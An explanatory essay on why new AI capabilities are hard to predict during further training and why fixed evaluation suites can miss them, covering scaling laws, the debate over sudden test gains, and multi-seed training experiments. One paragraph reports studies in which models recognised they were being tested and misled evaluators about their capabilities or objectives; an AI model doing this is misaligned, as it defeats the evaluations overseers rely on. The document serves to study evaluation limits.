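# The unpredictability of new AI capabilities during further training, and why it undermines fixed evaluation suites

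## What the UK government's 2023 analysis said, and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. They learn their abilities from very large amounts of text and other data, rather than having each one programmed in, so developers test a trained model to find out what it can do. Companies and governments rely on these tests when they judge whether a model is safe to release. But people often write the tests before they know what the next model will have learned, so a test's value depends partly on how well they can predict new capabilities.

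The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took a position on this in *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 discussion paper written to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park the following month. Eight outside experts commented on the text, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. DSIT stated that the paper represented neither government policy nor the reviewers' views. It also said that the paper concentrated on evidence for risks, and that some experts think some of those risks are overstated. The paper reviews other people's research, and its passages on prediction still describe late 2023 because the April 2025 update only added an annex of scenarios for 2030.

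### How a model learns, and how developers measure it

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and longest, a model processes an enormous body of text and predicts the next token at each point. A token is a string of characters that may be a whole word or part of one. The model's first predictions are random. The training algorithm then keeps adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

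Post-training is the training that follows pre-training. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. The UK government wrote in 2023 that models learn most of their core capabilities in pre-training. That has since shifted somewhat. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. "Further training" here means any additional training, whether a longer pre-training run, a return to pre-training with a finished model, or post-training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.

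Developers track pre-training through the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each word in a text of $T$ words, they take the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Perplexity expresses the loss $L$ on another scale, as $e^{L}$. Here it is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

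A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts the loss (or sometimes a test score) from the resources that go into training. A common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues used in a 2022 paper that DSIT cites, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the amount of training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Developers estimate the five constants from a set of small, cheap runs and then calculate the loss of a model that they can afford to train only once.

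People want models for downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing code, rather than for their loss. To measure performance on these tasks, evaluators assemble an evaluation suite, which is a set of tests. Each test has questions, rules for scoring the answers, and conditions under which the model works (how the evaluators phrase the request, what tools the model may use, and how much computing it may use). An evaluation suite is fixed if evaluators reuse the same questions, scoring rules, and conditions on later models.

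### DSIT's reasoning from loss to capabilities

DSIT began with scaling laws, which use compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) and data to forecast how well a model will predict the next word. The relationship had held while both grew by many orders of magnitude, but DSIT added that no one knew how long it would continue.

The UK government pointed out that low loss goes with good performance on many downstream tasks. A model that predicts code and mathematical text very well is more likely to solve programming puzzles and mathematics problems. Average scores over broad collections of tasks therefore also rise fairly predictably with compute. The government's examples were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks.

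Scores on single tasks are harder to predict than the average across many tasks, and forecasts of the average can be accurate even when every single-task forecast is poor. This is partly because errors cancel in an average. Suppose a forecaster predicts a model's score on 100 tasks and is wrong by about 10 points on each, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no connection between the errors. The errors mostly cancel, so the forecast of the average is off by only about one point. Real errors are connected to some degree, so they cancel less completely.

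A new skill can be similarly hard to see in a model's overall loss. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model that used to guess these answers learns to add. Its loss on those words falls from 5 to nearly 0, but its overall loss falls by only about 0.00005, which is too little for a developer to notice on the loss curve.

DSIT then cited examples of capabilities that showed no improvement up to a certain scale and improved rapidly after that. It acknowledged that researchers disagree about how to interpret such examples. Wei and colleagues had published curves of this kind in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues had replied in 2023 that the curves were artefacts of how researchers scored the tests. DSIT concluded that, "in any case", people "cannot currently reliably predict" which particular new skills extra compute and data will give a frontier model.

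By writing "in any case", DSIT meant the conclusion to stand whether or not the jumps are real. It can, because a capability that improves gradually may still surprise people if nobody was measuring it. But the dispute still matters. If most apparent jumps turn into smooth curves under a better measure, forecasters could extend those curves, and "cannot" would start to look too strong for capabilities that someone has thought to measure. DSIT also gave little direct support for the sentence. It wrote that developers had failed to anticipate many surprising capabilities before training, and that users had often been the ones to discover them, but it listed no cases at that point.

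Elsewhere in the paper DSIT made two further claims about testing, and these need separate treatment because neither depends on prediction.

The UK government's 2023 analysis said that researchers and users frequently find capabilities that tests before release had missed. Its only reference for this was a 2023 paper, *The Reversal Curse*, which found that language models that learn "A is B" do not thereby learn "B is A". This finding shows that models can surprise people, but with a missing ability rather than an unexpected one, so it does not support the claim. The analysis made a stronger point when it added that better prompts, tools and fine-tuning could raise a model's performance after its developers had finished testing it.

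The other claim is that behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model inputs and observe its outputs, cannot cover every case. Frontier models accept almost any text, so evaluators sample a tiny part of what users will eventually type, and DSIT described extrapolating reliably from the tested cases to the rest as an open problem. This limit applies to any such model, even one that is never trained further, so it is a reason for caution about all test results rather than old ones in particular.

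### Which models, and which predictions

DSIT's phrase about training a model "with more compute and data" could describe three different comparisons, which writers on the subject often treat as one.

- A larger new model against a smaller one. Developers normally start the larger model afresh, with more data and often with changed methods, so several things differ at once. DSIT's example of rapid progress was of this kind: on calculus questions GPT-3.5 scored below most humans, while GPT-4, released only months later, scored around the human median.
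- A later checkpoint against an earlier one from the same training run. The design of the model stays the same, and so does the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. What differs is how much training the model has had.
- A finished model before and after more training. Here the starting point is already capable, and the extra training often aims at a particular skill and costs a small fraction of the original run.

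DSIT's sentence is mainly about the larger new model. It appears under a heading on scaling laws, next to charts that compare models by training compute. Evidence from the other two comparisons is relevant but doesn't automatically transfer. A developer who saves checkpoints can test a model every few days and see when a skill appears, but nobody can test a larger model that hasn't been trained yet. Comparing a model before and after more training raises a problem that DSIT's sentence barely addresses. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release, and that capabilities can accumulate over successive rounds. Test results from release day then describe an earlier version of the product.

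A forecaster can fail to predict a capability such as arithmetic in four ways. Someone who never imagined that a text predictor might learn to add has failed to predict *which* capability would appear. Someone who had addition in mind, but could not tell if the next model would manage it, was unable to predict *whether* it would appear. A forecaster may be confident that addition will come and be wrong about *when*, which can mean at what model size, at what point in a training run, or in what year. A forecaster may also get all of this right and still misjudge *how strong* the capability will be, for example by expecting a model to add correctly 60% of the time when it does so 99% of the time.

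A scaling law for test scores estimates how strong a model will be on a test that already exists. A precursor, which is an earlier, measurable change in a model that signals a coming capability, would help predict when that capability will appear. Neither identifies capabilities that no one has thought of, and DSIT's sentence is about which new capabilities will appear.

FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standardised test for comparing models) made up of unpublished mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote to be hard for AI. When it came out in 2024, the best systems solved under 2% of them. Bengio and colleagues report a forecast in which experts gave a 50% chance that models would reach 55% accuracy on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had already reached about 25% on the benchmark. The forecasters knew which capability they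 were predicting and had a test for it, but they had to estimate when it would come and how strong it would be.

### The argument against a fixed suite

DSIT made its claims about prediction and about testing in separate parts of the paper. The following argument combines them and adds the missing steps.

1. Before a frontier model undergoes training, nobody can reliably list the specific new capabilities it will gain.
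2. Evaluators can write suitable questions, scoring rules and test conditions only for capabilities that they know of or suspect.
3. So a suite that evaluators fix before the training may fail to detect some capability that the trained model has.
4. Some capabilities of this sort could be dangerous, for example skill at cyberattacks or at helping people make biological weapons.
5. Developers and governments treat a low score on the suite as evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.
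6. So if they rely on a suite fixed before the training, they may release or use a model without knowing about a danger that it poses.

The conclusion is qualified by "may", so it is compatible with a fixed suite being right nearly every time. How worrying it is depends on how often detection fails and how bad the missed capabilities are, neither of which can be estimated from the argument alone.

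The claim that evaluators can only test for capabilities they know of or suspect is weaker than it looks, because it takes little to suspect one. FrontierMath, for example, contains questions that required more skill than any model had when they were written. Evaluators can run such a test on each new model and detect the capability when it arrives, even if every forecast of the date was wrong. Errors about timing therefore do limited damage to a suite, as long as evaluators run it often enough and its questions are hard enough to begin with. Errors about *which* capability will appear are more serious, because rerunning a suite can't detect a capability that none of its questions test.

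A defender of fixed suites could also argue that evaluators don't need a full list of capabilities, only a list of dangers, which is fairly short and stable. This seems a good reply, but it only narrows the problem to dangers that arise in ways nobody listed and listed dangers whose tests have stopped working.

Fixed suites also have the advantage that scores from different years are comparable. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who used a set of 170 research and software tasks to track AI systems from 2019 to 2025. They found that the length of task a system could complete, measured by how long it takes a human professional, doubled roughly every seven months. The researchers could not have measured that trend if they had changed the tasks for each model.

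How, then, does a suite stop working? There are three ways.

A test becomes saturated when its questions are so easy for the best models that they all score near the top, and their scores no longer distinguish them. By the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, one of the two broad benchmarks that DSIT had used to illustrate steady progress in 2023. A saturated test still shows that a model has a capability, but not how strong the capability is or whether the newest model is far ahead of the last one. The UK's AI Security Institute has since reported on tests that became too easy for models.

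The suite may also have no questions that test the new capability. For example, a suite of exam questions and coding exercises would not reveal an ability to persuade people, however good the model became at it.

The test conditions may also no longer bring out what the model can do. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing power and fine-tuning to draw out a model's abilities in a test. If evaluators reuse the conditions that got the best out of a 2023 model, they may badly underrate a later one that can use a web browser or benefits from a long time to work on a problem. Bengio and colleagues conclude that performance depends so heavily on the examples and the prompt that it is hard to prove, with high confidence, that a system cannot do something.

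Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can also spoil the test conditions. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions a small number of studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave outputs that misled the evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives. These were controlled experiments, and the update does not present them as a measure of how often this happens in ordinary testing. An old suite is vulnerable to this problem because its format may have become familiar to models.

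Of these failures, saturation is the easiest to notice because it shows in the scores. The other two are harder to notice, and they can make a model look safer than it is. Outdated test conditions produce a low score that looks the same as the score of a model that lacks the capability, and a missing question produces no score at all.

### The International AI Safety Report's position

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific review, which Bengio chairs. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), described the capabilities of general-purpose AI as difficult to estimate reliably and to define precisely. The full edition of January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept that judgement in nearly the same words. Both record that experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly,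 rapidly or extremely rapidly. Someone could be quite sure of the overall pace and still have no idea which skill will come next.

The 2026 edition addresses particular skills, on the whole more cautiously than DSIT did. Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily", and that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. In their chapter on the years to 2030, they say more flatly that researchers cannot reliably predict *when* specific capabilities will emerge. They add two qualifications missing from the 2023 paper: researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are, and nobody can yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

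The 2023 analysis defines "emergent capabilities" in two ways. The glossary defines them as capabilities that appear unexpectedly during training and would be hard to predict even with full knowledge of the setup. The chapter on future capabilities uses the term for sudden jumps in performance. Neither definition implies the other, because a jump can be predictable and a gradual gain can be a surprise. From here on, an emergent capability means one that is absent in smaller or less trained models and present in larger or more trained ones. This definition leaves open whether such capabilities appear suddenly or unpredictably, which has to be settled by evidence.

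The example given has a related problem. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The prompt made the difference, and it could have done so without further training. The example is therefore a better illustration of how test conditions can hide a capability than of a training run that surprised its developers.

Bengio and colleagues come close to the argument above in what they write about testing. They say that many common capability evaluations are outdated, and that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model may later fail. However, their main term, the "evaluation gap", is broader and often refers to tests that make a model look more capable than it is. This can happen when the model has seen the questions during training, or when it does well in tidy test conditions but poorly in real work. Counting every mention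 of the gap as evidence that tests *miss* capabilities would therefore overstate the support for that claim.

The 2023 paper and the 2026 report are also not two independent confirmations. Bengio reviewed the paper and chairs the report, the UK's AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat, and both documents summarise published research. The report does have a much wider base, with over 100 experts and an advisory panel whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The agreement between the two documents is decent evidence of how informed people read the research, but the quality of that research has to be judged from the studies themselves.

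## Mathematical explanations of sudden gains on tests

DSIT left open whether sudden gains on tests are real. The dispute goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) by Wei, Tay and colleagues, a survey of results other groups had already published. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent, as above, if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

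A typical chart of a sudden gain plots test score against training compute, on an axis where each step is a tenfold increase. The score stays at the level of guessing for several steps and then climbs steeply. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The GPT-3 family had no model between the last two sizes, so some of the abruptness comes from a gap in the data.

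Extrapolation went wrong in one of the cases. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion weights, later scored clearly better. But on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with only 62 billion weights beat chance where much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, possibly because of better training data. The same ability can therefore appear at different sizes in different models.

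### When every token has to be right

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules might hide steady progress by giving no credit for partly correct answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was improving in models whose scores were still flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a general explanation and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

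Suppose each answer on a test is 20 tokens long, and evaluators grade by exact match, meaning an answer earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, its expected score is $p^{20}$.

| Chance of getting each token right ($p$) | Exact-match score ($p^{20}$) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
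| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

When $p$ rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the exact-match score rises by about one percentage point. A slightly smaller increase in $p$, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the score by 70 percentage points. The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as $p$ rises.

To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law, $L(N) = (c/N)^{a}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. By the definition of loss, $p = e^{-L(N)}$, and the exact-match score on an answer of $m$ tokens is

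$$p^{m} = e^{-m\,(c/N)^{a}}$$

The score is a smooth function of $N$, but the $m$ in the exponent keeps it low until the loss falls to about $1/m$, where the score is 37%. On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. Models that already get most single tokens right can therefore still be on the flat, early part of the curve for long answers.

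Small tests make the start of the rise look more abrupt. At $p = 0.70$, a model would answer about one question in 1,250 correctly. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about 92% of the time, and evaluators would probably conclude that it could not do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring rule, from exact match to edit distance, which counts the tokens that need to be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. Scores then improved steadily instead of jumping. When they went back to exact match but generated many more questions, they found that the smaller models scored above chance.

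"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results because most model families other than GPT-3 could not be queried. Over 92% of the jumps on a hand-made list occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions. Widely used rules would account for many jumps whatever the cause, so this figure alone doesn't show that the rules cause them. In a more direct test, LaMDA's jumps under right-or-wrong marking disappeared when the same tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The paper also created a jump in small image networks whose errors fell smoothly. They seemed to gain an ability suddenly when scored by how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff.

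Some jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper says around a million), and a few of those could look like jumps by luck.

The same effect appears in current models when task length varies instead of model size. *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark on practical procedures, includes an exercise in putting a procedure's steps in order. The share of procedures that GPT-5.6-sol ordered exactly right fell from 86.8% with two steps to 33.1% with nine or more, while a score based on edit distance fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Most of the long orderings were nearly right, and some of those marked wrong may have been workable, since certain steps can be swapped.

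Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously attributes some earlier claims of emergence to the analysis, and allows that other abilities may really appear abruptly.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the questions and has $p = 0.9$ on the other half. Its average $p$ is 0.95, for which the formula gives 36%. Its actual score is the average of 100% and 12%, or 56%. Uneven difficulty of this kind always raises the score above the formula's prediction.

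In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of 20 software tasks. Success rates on the full chains were 33 percentage points higher than the product of the success rates on the separate tasks. Some of this gap probably comes from the grading, which checks the final result but skips earlier tasks that no later task depends on.

Errors can also accumulate faster than the formula predicts. On the repetitive tasks in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy was almost perfect for short sequences, but as sequences got longer it dropped to zero more abruptly than a constant error rate would produce. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) likewise reports that steps a model can do become harder inside a longer task. So $p^{20}$ is a good explanation of why a score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb, but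 a poor predictor of a particular model's score.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In a multiple-choice test the model only has to pick one option, so a sudden gain can't be explained by the need to get a long string of tokens right. Wei and colleagues (2022) gave this as a reason to think that scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the score on these tests depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one.

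Suppose a question has four options and, for simplicity, that models divide all of their probability among them. A smaller model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right answer, 0.25 to one wrong answer, and a little less to each of the other two. It picks the right answer, which is the most probable, and gets the point. A larger model assigns 0.35 to the right answer but 0.40 to that same wrong answer, so it fails the question even though its loss on the right answer is lower (1.05 rather than 1.20). A model can also gain a point without any change in the right answer's probability, if the probability of the leading wrong answer falls below it.

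Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion weights, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result tracked training compute across the models in a family. Their main example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. When they used the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, as a test must do to compare them, that share fell to about 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

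Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If the right answer has 0.35 and the three wrong ones split the rest equally, the Brier score is 0.56, where lower is better. If one wrong answer has 0.40 and the other two split the rest equally, the score is about 0.61. This qualifies the 2023 result on LaMDA, because a whole test can improve smoothly under the Brier score while the results on its individual questions remain hard to predict from compute.

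Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem either, because a shift of probability between two wrong options lowers the score only when one of them overtakes the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found some reason to think this could work, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left the forecasting to future work.

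### Skills learned one at a time

The scoring-rule explanation supposes that a model's underlying probabilities change smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from the opposite assumption. In their model, a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and at any moment it has either learned a given piece or it hasn't. It learns the most useful pieces first. They also assumed that the usefulness of the pieces follows a power law: the $k$-th most useful piece helps with a share $p_k$ of all predictions, where

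$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If each piece lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions where it helps, the avoidable loss that remains after $n$ pieces is proportional to the combined share of the pieces still missing:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

A calculation with $\alpha = 0.4$ shows why the jumps are hard to see in the overall loss. The 10th piece helps with about 1.3% of predictions and the 100th with about 0.05%. When the network learns the 100th piece, its loss on those few predictions drops at once, but its overall loss barely changes. Going from 100 pieces to 200 removes about 24% of the remaining avoidable loss, and going from 200 to 400 removes about 24% of what is left. Plotted on a chart, the overall loss looks like a smooth scaling curve, although it consists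 entirely of small jumps. If a network with twice as many weights can hold twice as many pieces, the curve is also a scaling law in model size.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with this structure, made up of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the answer, so a network that uses only some of them can't do better than guessing. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each one. The average loss across subtasks followed a power law.

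Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the smoothing in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. With 64 tasks of this type, the average loss took 22.6 times as much training to fall as the loss on a typical single task. They also changed the assumption that skills are independent, which Michaud and colleagues had flagged as doubtful. When tasks shared a component, the loss on one task fell partway, paused, and fell again once the network had learned the shared part. Networks generally learned common skills earlier, but the order also depended on which skills they already had and how often the training data required each skill.

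Real language models fit this theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. On a few tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They could explain this if most predictions draw on many pieces at once, but they conceded that treating learning as smooth might be simpler. When they grouped a small model's predictions into apparent skills, the sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory required −1.08. They put the uncertainty of that measurement at 0.2 or more, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

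*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) provides somewhat better evidence. Its method splits changes in a language model's loss according to the directions in which the weights move, and groups predictions that change together. Some groups corresponded to recognisable points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These groups showed sudden changes that did not appear in the ordinary loss curves.

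Mechanisms other than quanta also produce power laws, so a power law does not show that quanta exist. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a model in which networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper offers a rival account in which learning one skill allows the network to start learning the next.

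### What an evaluator can do with these explanations

Evaluators choose their scoring rules, so the 2023 argument is the easiest to act on. On an existing test with 20-token answers, edit distance will show a model improving from six errors to four, while exact match rises only from 0.08% to 1.2%. Evaluators can also add questions to distinguish a low score from zero. Both changes give earlier warning for modest effort.

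But people often need the exact answer. Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that 37 may be closer than −2.591 to the sum of 15 and 23, but that giving it partial credit seems unhelpful when the task is to add. He agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could forecast exact-match scores, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Tests on later, larger models are needed to show how often real tasks scale smoothly enough for such forecasts.

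Graders also need to know the parts of a task before they can give partial credit. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete in training whose jumps get steadily higher, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short period. A coach can measure the height of the jumps, but for many complex tasks nobody knows how to break the work into simpler, predictable components until someone has solved it, so there may be nothing to measure as the model improves. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made the related objection that the scoring-rule argument doesn't explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when.

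When a model is already highly accurate on single steps, a small further gain can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a model that completes each step of a task with probability $p$, with independent errors. The longest task that it finishes at least half the time has about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. On a test of single steps, this tenfold difference would appear as a gain of less than one percentage point, and evaluators might already consider the test saturated. The exact figures depend on the independence assumption, but the large effect of small gains is a good reason to include long tasks in an evaluation suite.

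For multiple-choice tests, evaluators can save the probability a model assigns to each option along with its score. They can then see whether the model is close to getting a question right, or whether a wrong option's probability is approaching that of the correct one. This helps with diagnosis, but it isn't yet a method for forecasting sudden gains.

The quantization model explains why the overall loss gives so little warning about a particular skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest instead estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text, and using that to forecast when the model will learn it. They set the frequencies themselves in their artificial problem, but estimating the frequency for a skill like finding security flaws in code would be far harder. If Minniti and colleagues are right, a forecaster would also need to know what the model had already learned by then.

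None of these methods helps with a capability that nobody has identified, because evaluators then have no answers to rescore, no options to compare and no skill whose frequency they could estimate. Wei points out that people haven't tested all possible tasks, so they don't know everything today's models can do, let alone what the next models will be able to do.

### What the formulas leave open

The calculation with $p^{20}$ proves that a steady rise in $p$ is enough to make a score jump, but only measurement can show whether $p$ rises steadily in a real model. Wei gives an example in which it may not. On a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink as models grew. Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, likewise told Quanta Magazine that the literature still contains jumps even with one-step predictions or continuous scores. Results from some small training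 runs also stay two-peaked under continuous scores.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked single predictions through the training of Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. In one task the model had to supply only the next token of a repeated sequence, so answer length could not have caused a jump. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

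Even this isn't conclusive by itself, because a probability is a nonlinear function of the loss. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 10 to 0, the probability stays below 1% until the loss reaches 4.6, and most of the rise comes near the end. Baherwani and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model has components called attention heads, which control which earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers copied the attention patterns of a few heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and this recovered most of the missing performance. The gain therefore depended on an identifiable change inside the model. The experiment was small and used simple tasks, so it doesn't show that complex skills in frontier models arrive in the same way.

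Krakauer and colleagues argue that claims of emergence should rest on this kind of internal evidence. They point out that in complexity science, emergence requires a new organisation within the system that permits a simpler description of its behaviour, but the change need not be sudden. A jump on a test is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense.

Test curves alone can't show which explanation is right, because both can fit the same curve. A steep exact-match curve may come from tokens that improve steadily, or from a model that learns a whole procedure at once and then gets all 20 tokens right. A smooth loss curve may come from gradual learning or from thousands of separate jumps. A sharp drop in the loss on one token could also be noise in a single training run, as Michaud and colleagues note. They proposed training several models of each size with different random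 seeds to see whether the average loss across seeds falls smoothly or still drops sharply.

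## Experiments that repeat small training runs

Training involves random choices, so two models can end up with different skills even if they have the same design, data and computing power. The random seed sets those choices, and researchers can measure their effect by training the same model many times with different seeds. A developer who trains a frontier model only once can't tell whether its success or failure at a task is typical of such runs or due to chance.

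Repeated runs are rare even well below frontier scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that researchers who compare training methods on models of 1 to 8 billion weights seldom use several independent seeds. *SPICE* (2026) reports one run per setting for models of up to 551 million weights, because of the cost. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that at 1.3 billion weights, changing only the seed, which sets the starting weights and data order, can move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as many of the gains researchers hope to detect.

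Models much smaller than frontier models are cheap enough to train hundreds of times. Repeated runs can show how much chance can affect the outcome of training, although the effect may be smaller or larger in a frontier model.

### Two clusters on an addition task

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they marked the position of each digit and had the models write the answer backwards. They used 200 seeds at each model size and graded by exact match. Each run took at most six hours on one graphics processor.

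At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters. Some models could add the longer numbers fairly reliably, and others almost never could. As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped, because at some size the high-scoring cluster came to contain more runs than the low-scoring one.

There was also a real threshold in model size. The smallest models never succeeded, and successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

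On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found a range of widths in which wider models were less likely to succeed, although the successful ones kept improving as width increased.

Exact match might have created the clusters, since it gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models by their loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over all the problems. This score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, and the runs still formed two clusters. Scoring only the worst token may exaggerate differences between runs, but the same researchers also found clusters under ordinary loss in a larger model (described below).

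### What one run per size would show

Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. A model that learns it scores 80% on a test, and a model that doesn't scores zero. Over many runs, the average scores at the three sizes are 8%, 40% and 72%, a steady rise. A developer who trains one model per size will see one of these patterns instead:

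| Result of the three runs | Chance |
|---|---|
| Small model fails, medium and large succeed | 40.5% |
| Small and medium fail, large succeeds | 40.5% |
| All three fail | 4.5% |
| All three succeed | 4.5% |
| A model succeeds and a larger one fails | 10% |

In 81% of cases the developer sees a single jump from 0% to 80%, which is equally likely to come at the medium or the large size. In another 4.5% the skill never appears. The developer could not tell from the three scores that the small model had a one-in-ten chance of acquiring the skill.

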